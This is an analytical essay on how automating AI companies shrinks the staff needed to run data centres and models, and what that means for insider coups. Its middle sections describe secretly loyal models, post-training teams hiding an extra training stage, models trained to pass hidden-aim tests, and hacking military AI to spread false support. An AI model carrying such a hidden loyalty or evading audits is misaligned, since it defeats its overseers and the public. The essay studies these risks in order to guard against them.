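OpenAI's first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, gives an idea of how many people outside the developer's payroll a stack depends on. Advisor Perspectives (2025) carried a Bloomberg article on jobs at Texas data centres, and the trade publication Data Center Dynamics looked through Oracle's job listings for the site.

| Site | People | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
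| Abilene | 57 | Minimum number of jobs guaranteed |
| Abilene, first phase | About 100 | "High-skilled" jobs expected |
| Abilene, Oracle only | At least 35 | Openings for technicians, besides night technicians, site leads and other managers |
| All Microsoft data centres in Texas | 325 | Employees, in a report from April 2024 |
| All Microsoft data centres in Texas | 791 | Employees and contractors expected by the end of 2026 |

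These are small numbers for such expensive buildings, but construction takes far more people. Gizmodo quotes a Microsoft estimate of more than 2,892 jobs at the peak. So a developer that keeps building data centres depends on many more people than one that only runs those it already has.

The first phase at Abilene draws 200 megawatts, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. With about 100 staff, it has one person for every two megawatts. At that rate, the planned 1.2-gigawatt campus would need about 600 people. The real figure is probably lower, because a campus six times the size doesn't need six times as many managers or security chiefs. But a developer that uses several such campuses could easily depend on more than a thousand people in data centres alone.

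They work for several firms. At Abilene, Oracle hires the technicians, and Crusoe, one of the site's developers, expected the site to have jobs for turbine operators and maintenance workers. The site takes electricity from the Texas grid and also has its own gas turbines, with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts. About 20 kilometres away, Vantage is developing another site for OpenAI's use, and Oracle owns the chips there too, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). These firms also depend on the makers of chips, turbines and cooling equipment, and on the people who run the grid.

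Robots have only begun to take over the physical work. Wilkins (2026), *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers*, reports that Meta is testing robotic arms from several firms in its data centres. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* mentions jobs such as switching machines off and on and handling network connections, and cites a worker who worries that robots could replace 80% of the human workload. That figure was not measured, but even if it proved right, a campus with 600 staff would still need 120. ServerNews' *Meta✴ внедряет роботов в ЦОД для замены людей* (2026), a Russian summary of *Wired*'s reporting on the tests, describes progress as very slow so far.

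All this makes a strong case that the stack will need many people for years, but a weaker case that those people could stop anyone from misusing it. A technician can follow a work order to replace a failed processor without learning which model the machine was running or who controls it. Chow (2026), in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, an investigation of worker safety at Abilene, begins with a truck driver delivering a concrete box of electrical components. The site needed the delivery, but the driver didn't need to know anything about OpenAI's management to make it. Contractors like this can keep working through a change of control without hearing of it.

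The firms that employ them have more leverage, because whoever owns the chips can switch them off. Switching them off takes a few managers who know what is going on and are willing to break a very large contract, so the hundreds of people below those managers add little to the check.

### How many people AI needs altogether

The count gets far larger if it includes everyone who makes the chips, mines the materials and generates the power. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of METR guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track how the number shrinks.

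Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that it would have enough robots, factories and mines to keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited mainly by the AI that controls them, which could improve as AI progresses. Lee thinks that their hands, durability and repair costs are also far behind, and that companies will find it cheaper to have specialised machines do up to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest.

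Lee's version applies Amdahl's law to geography. If a mine in Chile needs a human for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile and can't spend the rest of the day repairing cables in Texas. Thousands of such places would each need someone, however little there was to do.

Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks stayed, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work it out by reading and experimenting.

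They come closer on a weaker milestone, in which AI directs people wearing cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, though he expects it would still take tens of millions of people. In a data centre, it would weaken the technicians' position without reducing their number, because a skilled technician who refused to work would be much easier to replace if any willing person with an earpiece could do the job.

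A small group would need much less than self-sufficiency. Five people in charge of a developer could keep buying chips and electricity from an economy full of humans. They might also need the stack for only a few months, in which case they could do without new chips. Suppose 1% of the machines fail each month and nobody repairs them. About 94% would still work after six months, and about 55% after five years. Power and cooling failures can disable many more machines at once, since one broken pump can stop a whole hall, so the group would still want somebody on site.

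### Shortages of computing power

The last argument concerns research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much mental labour, while its computing power kept growing at the usual rate.

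Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. They guessed that progress would be two to 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were. The copies could design better experiments, catch subtle bugs and stop failing runs early. They could also run many more small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time. But some methods that work in large models fail in small ones, so a company can't test everything with small experiments.

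The sample was tiny, the interviewers found participants through their own contacts, and the answers are now more than two and a half years old. Statistical evidence hasn't settled the question either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. If it is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds research back however much labour a company adds.

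Whitfill and Wu's first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace computing power quite easily. Their second model assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models, and such experiments grow more expensive every year. It gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. The 27 observations are too few to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that in every year, every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because the only figure they had was for OpenAI in 2024.

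Even the more pessimistic result wouldn't mean that the stack needs more operators. A cluster takes about the same care whether ten or ten thousand experiments are waiting for it, and if computing power is what limits research, hiring people won't speed it up much. In fact, the interviews suggest that research could do without a surprising amount of its labour. If 900 times the labour makes progress only two to 20 times as fast, and that relation holds at every scale, halving the labour would slow progress by only 7–26%.

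Forethought notes that a company with abundant mental labour might still need people to maintain and expand its physical infrastructure and to meet outside stakeholders. This is one limit identified in the interviews on how far staff numbers could fall, and it is unrelated to experiments.

A shortage of computing power could still delay when a handful of people can run the stack, because agents good enough to take over operations would arrive later. But once a developer had such agents, a slowdown in research wouldn't force it to rehire its engineers.

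## The case that insiders could act earlier, and which staff numbers matter

Forecasters who expect full automation by about 2028 and sceptics who expect it much later are both estimating when a handful of people could keep the whole stack running for years. Insiders who wanted to seize power might be able to act sooner. It might be enough for them to control one training run for a few weeks or use a finished model for a few months. They wouldn't need to serve the public, beat competitors to a better model or replace broken processors for five years.

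How much of the stack the insiders would have to run depends on whether their colleagues knew. In a covert plot, hundreds of unsuspecting engineers would keep the cluster and the public service going, and the plotters would only have to do the secret part, such as adding hidden training to a model. In an open plot, colleagues would walk out or resist, but the plotters could drop whatever they didn't need. Of the 66 people whom OpenAI credited with training, serving and securing GPT-4, 34 worked on serving or security. A group that only wanted to use an existing model could start from those 34, and would need fewer people if it cut off public access.

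A few months could also make a large difference. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research.

This view still requires very capable AI. Forethought analyses systems that surpass top human experts at tasks like designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. But such systems could exist before agents have taken over every job at the company that built them.

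### How automation removes people who could refuse

Davidson wrote Forethought's study with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in April 2025. They identify three risk factors for coups.

One is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, meaning it openly obeys one leader. In their example, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but managers argue that these would hurt productivity. The company can settle on this rule without anyone planning a coup. The system will then carry out legal but unethical orders, possibly including an order to corrupt the next model.

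Another is a secret loyalty, where an AI system seems to serve its institution but works for somebody else. In 2025, Forethought judged that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would be very hard, partly because it would take so much technical work. Agents could do that work, with few people left to notice. The first secretly loyal model would be the hardest to make, since the company's other models might detect the attempt and oppose it. After that, secretly loyal models would help make the next ones.

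The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use far more capable AI than everyone else. Forethought expects there to be fewer frontier developers, and fewer people at each one who can use its best models. Companies have good security reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from most employees, but a chief executive can insist on an exception. Researchers will also lose their main reason for having access once AI does the research.

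The risk factors reinforce one another. For example, openly obedient agents could plant secret loyalties, and someone with exclusive access to the best AI could hide those loyalties from less capable auditors.

All of this weakens an old check on power, which is that people sometimes refuse to cooperate. Forethought cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior American officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers have often refused to join coups, and whistleblowers make it harder for companies to get away with wrongdoing. Unlike someone who refuses an order, a whistleblower can be a check on a plan that doesn't need their help, as long as they find out about it.

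### People a plot needs and people who could stop it

The number of people who must cooperate with a plot can therefore differ greatly from the number who could notice and stop it. The engineer who runs the secret training must cooperate, but a colleague with no part in the plot could come across the training in the records and stop it.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson thought the people best placed to give a model a secret loyalty would be those who do its post-training, the late stage of training that shapes a model's personality and goals. They could add an extra stage and leave it out of their reports. Ideally, they would also have help from the team that tests models for hidden aims. But if they could read the testers' code, they could train the model to pass the tests without their help. The plot might therefore need one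 team or two, depending on who can read that code. Davidson and his host, Daniel Filan, both said they didn't know much about how AI companies organise these teams.

Many more people could discover the loyalty. Davidson mentioned employees with special tools for analysing models, outsiders who test a model through its public interface, and anyone who looks through the records of its training data. If a copy of the weights survived, someone might discover the loyalty five years later with a new kind of test.

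Automation reduces the number of people a plot needs, but a company can decide how many witnesses it keeps. If agents take over an engineer's work and the company pays her to review what they do, a plot no longer needs her help, but she can still expose it. If the company dismisses her, it loses a witness. Forethought recommends that companies keep many people involved after automation, give employees from several teams access to AI as capable as the executives use, and log sensitive requests and review them carefully. These measures would preserve some of the staff's influence even if the company no longer needed their labour.

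### Four thresholds

Staff would first lose the ability to halt the company's work by quitting. The developer might still need 50 or 100 people, but it would no longer have to give in when 700 threatened to quit. Employees could still refuse particular orders, or leave and talk to journalists. Forethought warns that AI workers could make strikes ineffective against a country's new regime. A company would be much easier to keep running than a country, but the study doesn't estimate how many employees a company would need.

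A second threshold comes when one hand-picked team can do everything a plot requires. Until then, the plot's leader needs help from whoever happens to work in several departments, and it's hard to find a willing person in every necessary job. With a single team, the leader can recruit for loyalty and keep the work away from everyone else. Davidson's example suggests that lax file permissions could bring a company to this threshold before agents had taken over much of its work. He gave no team size, but ten people seems a reasonable figure for illustration.

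Once a handful of people, say five, can run the whole stack, conspirators no longer need help from anyone outside the plot. All five can know each other well and expect a share of the power. Ordinary employees with nothing to gain, whose work the conspirators used to need, can no longer block the plot by refusing. Forethought describes a few executives directly commanding a huge AI workforce, but it doesn't single out the number five, and five people are not obviously more dangerous than eight.

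Five conspirators still have to trust one another, since any of them could back out or report the rest. If one person is enough, that check disappears too. Forethought's study treats one person commanding millions of AI systems as the extreme case, and adds that the leader of a successful coup could later replace even close allies with AI. With one person in control, only the AI itself could refuse from within the company. This is one reason the study recommends that developers train models not to help with planting secret loyalties or getting around security.

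The last two thresholds therefore come from Forethought, which gives no exact numbers for them. The hand-picked team is an inference from Davidson's interview, and the failed walkout extends the study's general claims about strikes to a single company.

### The arithmetic of refusal

A simple model shows why the number of people matters so much. Suppose a plot needs *n* people, and each of them independently goes along with probability *p*. Then

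chance that nobody refuses = *p*^*n*

| People needed | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Practically 0 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If each person is 90% likely to go along, a plot that needs 100 people has about one chance in 38,000 that nobody refuses. A plot that needs ten has about one chance in three, and one that needs three has nearly three chances in four. Anyone who starts worrying only when a handful of people would be enough will therefore have missed a large part of the increase.

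But no headcount is safe for every value of *p*. The chance that nobody refuses falls to one half at 69 people if *p* is 0.99, between six and seven people if *p* is 0.9, and one person if *p* is 0.5. Nobody has measured *p* for a coup at an AI company, and it would surely depend on what the leader asked people to do. Someone who would never knowingly help overthrow a government might still copy a file if that seemed harmless.

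The assumption that people decide independently is also wrong, in ways that mostly help the plotters. For example, leaders can choose whom to ask. Suppose a plot needs five people, and each of a company's 100 engineers has a 10% chance of being willing. The chance that five engineers picked at random would all agree is 1 in 100,000. But if the engineers can do each other's jobs and the leader can tell who is willing, the plot only needs at least five of the 100 to be willing, and the chance of that is about 98%.

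Recognising who would agree is the difficult part. A leader who asked one engineer after another would have to approach about 50 on average to find five, and the 45 who refused would then know about the plot. Selection works far better for a leader who has spent years promoting loyal people than for one who has to recruit in a hurry.

People also respond to the same pressures, such as a national emergency, a large financial reward or the sight of colleagues going along. Suppose the pressure works in half of all cases, so that each person complies with probability 0.99, and fails in the other half, where the probability is 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all 100 people comply rises from 0.00003 to 0.18, because they now tend to comply or refuse together. For three people, it rises only from 0.73 to 0.75. Shared pressure therefore matters most for large groups, whose size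 would otherwise offer the best protection. Colleagues' influence can also work against the plotters, since one public refusal may encourage others.

Secrecy changes the calculation again. An engineer who thinks she is running a routine experiment has nothing to refuse, so the plotters can count on her about as much as on any working day. She may still work out later what she was helping with. If *w* people could discover the plot, and each independently discovers and reports it with probability *q*, then

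chance of success = *p*^*n* × (1 − *q*)^*w*

Suppose a plot needs five people, with *p* at 0.9, and each of 100 witnesses has a 2% chance of exposing it. The plot succeeds about 8% of the time. If the company cuts the number of witnesses to 20, that rises to 39%, although the plot still needs five people. These probabilities are invented, but they show how layoffs could make a coup easier even if the plotters would never have needed the people laid off.

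### OpenAI's staff letter

The best-known case of AI employees acting together happened at OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of its 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three directors holding out resigned and reversed their decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive within days.

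The 747 signers clearly did not all decide independently. Wccftech reports that some employees felt pressured to sign. They also had a lot of money at stake, because a planned sale of OpenAI shares would have fallen through. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, citing Business Insider, quotes a former employee who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, so they don't show how many people felt this way. The speed of the signing is weaker evidence of pressure. About 500 people had signed at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, but some of the later signers may not have seen the letter earlier.

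Even with such extraordinary agreement, 23 of the 770 employees hadn't signed. In a random group of 100 employees, the chance that everyone had signed is only about 4%. For a group of ten, it is about 74%. The 23 didn't necessarily object, and some may have been on holiday. But the figures support the model's basic point that a large group will usually contain someone who doesn't go along.

The letter also shows the leverage staff would lose at the first threshold. The directors had the legal authority to choose a chief executive, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its employees. If agents had been able to keep the models running, the board could have waited. But the staff also had powerful allies. Investors were trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft signalled that it wouldn't object, as South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*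 reports. We can't tell whether the letter would have worked without them.

The employees used their power to protect a chief executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him. Staff who own valuable shares may well side with the person they expect to make those shares more valuable, so a company that needs many people doesn't necessarily have many who will stand up to its leader. We also can't tell from the letter how many employees would help with a coup, because signing it was legal and popular, and signers had the prospect of jobs at Microsoft if the threat failed.

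### How many people past coups needed

Very small groups of soldiers have carried out successful military coups. Forethought, citing research by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, reports that 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Ghana's 1966 coup involved about 500 of the army's 10,000 soldiers, or 5%.

Davidson explained to AXRP how so few can win, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers generally don't want to fight their own army, so they try to end up on the winning side. To convince them that the coup has already succeeded, plotters seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy some important buildings. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes more believable. Plotters may also gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone in the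 room has agreed, and wait for somebody to object. Most of the army may dislike the new rulers, but each soldier takes a risk by finding out whether others do too. Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces can be enough if the rest do nothing.

These figures count only the soldiers who took part, not everyone whose help mattered. The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's book, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, quotes her observation that plotters who coordinate extensively beforehand may not have to move any troops visibly. A tiny force could therefore mean that many officers had already agreed. Civilian support is also a common and perhaps critical part of coups, according to Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature*.

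One of Forethought's examples is also doubtful. Forethought says that 150 soldiers successfully overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in 1963. Marshall's *Conflict Trends in Africa* dates the event to February 1964 and doesn't code it as a successful coup, unlike Ghana's in 1966. The plotters had enough people to capture M'Ba, but too few to hold off the French troops who put him back in office within days.

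Looking only at small coups that worked makes coups seem easier than they are. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,000 coup events between 1945 and 2023, of which 443 succeeded, 352 failed and 205 never got beyond a conspiracy. So about 56% of the coups that plotters launched succeeded. The number of abandoned conspiracies is probably too low, since plotters who give up quietly leave little for researchers to find. The totals also don't show whether small groups did better than large ones.

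The most useful lesson for an AI company is that a small group can win a military coup because everyone else waits to see what happens. Today, a company's engineers can bring down the service by staying at home, so a plotter needs most of them to keep working. Once agents can do their jobs, their absence would hardly hinder the plotter, and the company would become more like an army during a coup.

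### From a company to a state

One objection is that running an AI company doesn't give anyone control of a country. Police could arrest five people in an office, and a government could order the power company to cut off their data centres. Arms manufacturers have long made weapons, but Davidson told AXRP that he knew of none that had used them to stage a coup. He suggested that this is because the weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and because a country buys from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire.

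AI could weaken both obstacles, by replacing soldiers and by concentrating military technology in one or two companies. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

| Route | How it works | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military systems openly obey one person, even when that person orders a coup | Autonomous forces |
| Secret loyalty | Military systems obey someone outside the official chain of command | Autonomous forces that secretly loyal AI helped to build |
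| Hacking | Attackers disable some systems and take over others | Autonomous forces with shared weaknesses |
| Secret build-up | Plotters design and manufacture their own weapons | AI and robots that can do the work without people |

All four routes still depend on a large change in how armies fight or how factories work. A handful of people who could run today's models would not gain any of these routes just because their company needed fewer engineers. The study does allow for coups without autonomous weapons. In one scenario, officers hack an AI system that most of the military relies on for advice, and use it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. The hacked system serves the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, but the plotters are military officers, not employees of an AI company.

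Davidson himself raised several doubts about a coup by a company. He expects an army to have hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, rather than one general-purpose model controlling every drone and robot. The company's model would have to corrupt enough of these systems without the military or its other contractors noticing, and the military already looks for foreign spies and sabotage. He told AXRP that this might be too hard.

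The plotters would also have to trust their own model. Filan argued that an executive who gave an AI system a secret loyalty should worry that it had other hidden aims and might keep the power it had helped to seize. Davidson replied that a company could have tests that its model had never learned to beat, and so could be fairly confident in it. But he agreed that real concern about misaligned AI would make executives more hesitant to spread AI systems through the military.

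The best reply to the objection is that a secret loyalty doesn't need an army on the day someone creates it. Insiders could plant it while their company was still an ordinary business, then wait for later models to inherit it and for governments to buy those models. In that case, the number of staff who could have caught it matters years before any soldier or robot is involved. But waiting also increases the risk of discovery. If auditors had a 20% chance of finding the loyalty each year, it would have only about a one in three chance of surviving for five years.

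A head of state could avoid most of these difficulties. Davidson pointed out that a president could openly demand military AI that obeys them, claim that this is what being commander-in-chief means, and push the policy through. The president would still need a developer to supply the AI. Employees could put pressure on Google over the Pentagon's Project Maven because the company depended on their work. At a developer run by five people, the president would have to persuade only those five.

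## What the trend in task length says about running infrastructure

All of these views depend on how quickly agents improve. The best-known measure of that is METR's time horizon, which has been growing exponentially. Two more years of the same growth would give agents that can do tasks that take a person a work-year. Even those agents may not be able to run a cluster, because METR tests agents on separate tasks with a clear end, and running a cluster is a different kind of work.

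### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the version METR used until this spring, with about four human attempts at a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate.

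Each AI agent then tries every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success), and *β* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1.

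A horizon of 27 hours refers to tasks that take a person 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The even chance of success at that length is an average, and an agent's chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a company dividing work between agents and operators, this is better than an even chance on every task, because the company can learn which jobs to keep for people.

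### From one hour to 27

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had been doubling every 207 days. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour. GPT-5 passed two hours in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in December, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, and agents had nearly exhausted a larger set too, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

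*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The new tasks have their own weakness, because most of their human completion times are estimates, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

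We can't treat the old and new figures as one trend. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would be little more than one doubling in nine months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 68 hours. Most likely, the new tasks are harder for agents than older tasks of the same length, so the new scale gives lower numbers.

The change of scale also makes predictions hard to grade. Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. METR's figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, but it comes from different tasks, so it doesn't show that she was wrong to change her mind.

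METR also tried tasks that need judgment, where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. The staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to measure a doubling time.

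### Extending the line

If the doubling time stays constant at *d* months, then

months until the horizon reaches *L* hours = *d* × log₂(*L*/27)

Going from 27 hours to a work-month of 167 hours takes about a sixfold increase, or 2.6 doublings. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes about a 74-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. Time in the table runs from 20 November 2026, when METR published its update.

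| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, as in November 2026 | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4 months | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 6.8 months, as in March 2025 | May 2028 | May 2030 |

The dates depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon in November was half of 27 hours, every date in the first row would be one doubling time, or 3.6 months, later. Even a tenfold error would move the dates by only a year.

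But past results don't show which curve to extend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's earlier results. The models fit about equally well but make very different predictions about the future. Lifland and colleagues now rely mainly on other evidence. October 2028 is therefore a fair estimate if the present trend continues, but there is little evidence on whether it will.

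### What higher reliability does

An agent that fails half the time can't look after a training cluster. The relevant measure for that job is the length of task an agent can complete at least 99% of the time, which METR doesn't report.

The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to calculate it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. The idea is that a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and longer tasks have more steps. Success then decays like a radioactive material:

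chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon, *h*, is the half-life. The longest task that the agent completes with probability *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*), which is about a third of *h* for 80% success and 1/69 of *h* for 99%. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 99% horizon is 23 minutes.

METR's logistic curve produces a different estimate. It predicts 99% success at a task length of *h* × (1/99)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *β* can be calculated from the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons. In the March 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. If the ratio is four, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to a 16-minute horizon at 99%.

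The ratio can be much larger for more recent models. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50% success and a little over an hour for 80%. If the 80% horizon is 65 minutes, the ratio is 11 and the 99% horizon is 15 seconds. A model with the same ratio and a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of 34 seconds.

The table starts from a 50% horizon of 27 hours in each case. The last column assumes that the 99% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months.

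| Curve | 80% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99% horizon reaches one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 2 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes | April 2027 |
| Logistic, ratio of 4 | 6.8 hours | 85 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes | June 2027 |
| Logistic, ratio of 11 | 2.4 hours | 10 minutes | 34 seconds | Under 1 second | November 2028 |

A horizon of under one second is absurd, and it shows how little we can learn from these curves about very high success rates. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Even the 80% figure isn't an independent measurement. In a separate note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that it fits a single two-parameter curve to easy and hard tasks together, so an agent that gets better at hard tasks can get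 a lower 80% horizon.

The way the curve treats a few odd failures on short tasks can change the estimated 99% horizon more than tenfold. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and these failures make the curve shallower. An experiment in METR's modelling note replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. With those figures, the 99% horizon comes out at about four minutes instead of 15 seconds.

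An agent may not have a 99% horizon at all. If it failed 2% of even the shortest tasks, it would never reach 99% success at any task length. One of the alternative curves in the note caps success at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. Companies deal with these human errors by adding checks and ways to undo mistakes.

Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably isn't constant, and that agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than his first model implied. That makes the 23-minute estimate too optimistic. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites fits of a more flexible curve that allows the failure rate to decline during a task. Applied to a 27-hour horizon, these fits give a 99% horizon of between one and 15 minutes.

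Zhao also shows that the decline in the failure rate could be an illusion. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each of two kinds of task, but the rate is higher for one kind. As tasks get longer, overall success first falls fast because the agent fails more of the harder tasks. Once it fails nearly all of those, overall success falls only as fast as success on the easier tasks. The combined curve flattens, as if the agent became less likely to fail the longer it worked, even though its failure rate doesn't fall during any individual task.

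There is good evidence that agents fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Zhao cites a related finding that when an agent has to succeed four times out of four, its 50% horizon is only 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. It would be four times shorter if the failure rate were constant and the same for every task.

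If an unattended agent keeps failing at the same kinds of task, trying again often won't help. But consistent failures are easier to plan for. If an agent almost always fixes full disks and almost never fixes a certain network fault, the company can send every such network fault to an engineer. An average success rate of 95% could then mean that engineers handle one incident in 20, all of a recognisable kind, with few surprises in the rest. The company can't plan this way for a fault that nobody has seen before.

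### How well the measurements hold up

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the curve from the data. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both of their models predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the standard curve did on all 12 of their measures.

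This finding matters more for operations than for research, because a lot of incident work probably falls in that range. If the time a person needs for one of these tasks is such a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent, the difference between a 99% horizon of 23 minutes and one of four minutes may not mean much. A developer would learn more by testing its agents on its own incidents than by timing its engineers on them.

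Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their own estimate of each AI's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled chart was almost identical to METR's. So METR's line may track ability well even where the hours on its axis are misleading. They also warn that longer tasks may not follow the same pattern. October 2028 is too early if difficulty rises steeply between a work-month and a work-year, and too late if difficulty is flat over that range.

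*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested a different weakness, which is that METR treats human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, which would shift the work-year date by about two months. The horizons themselves are less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date by about four months.

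ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the times people took on hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and true horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

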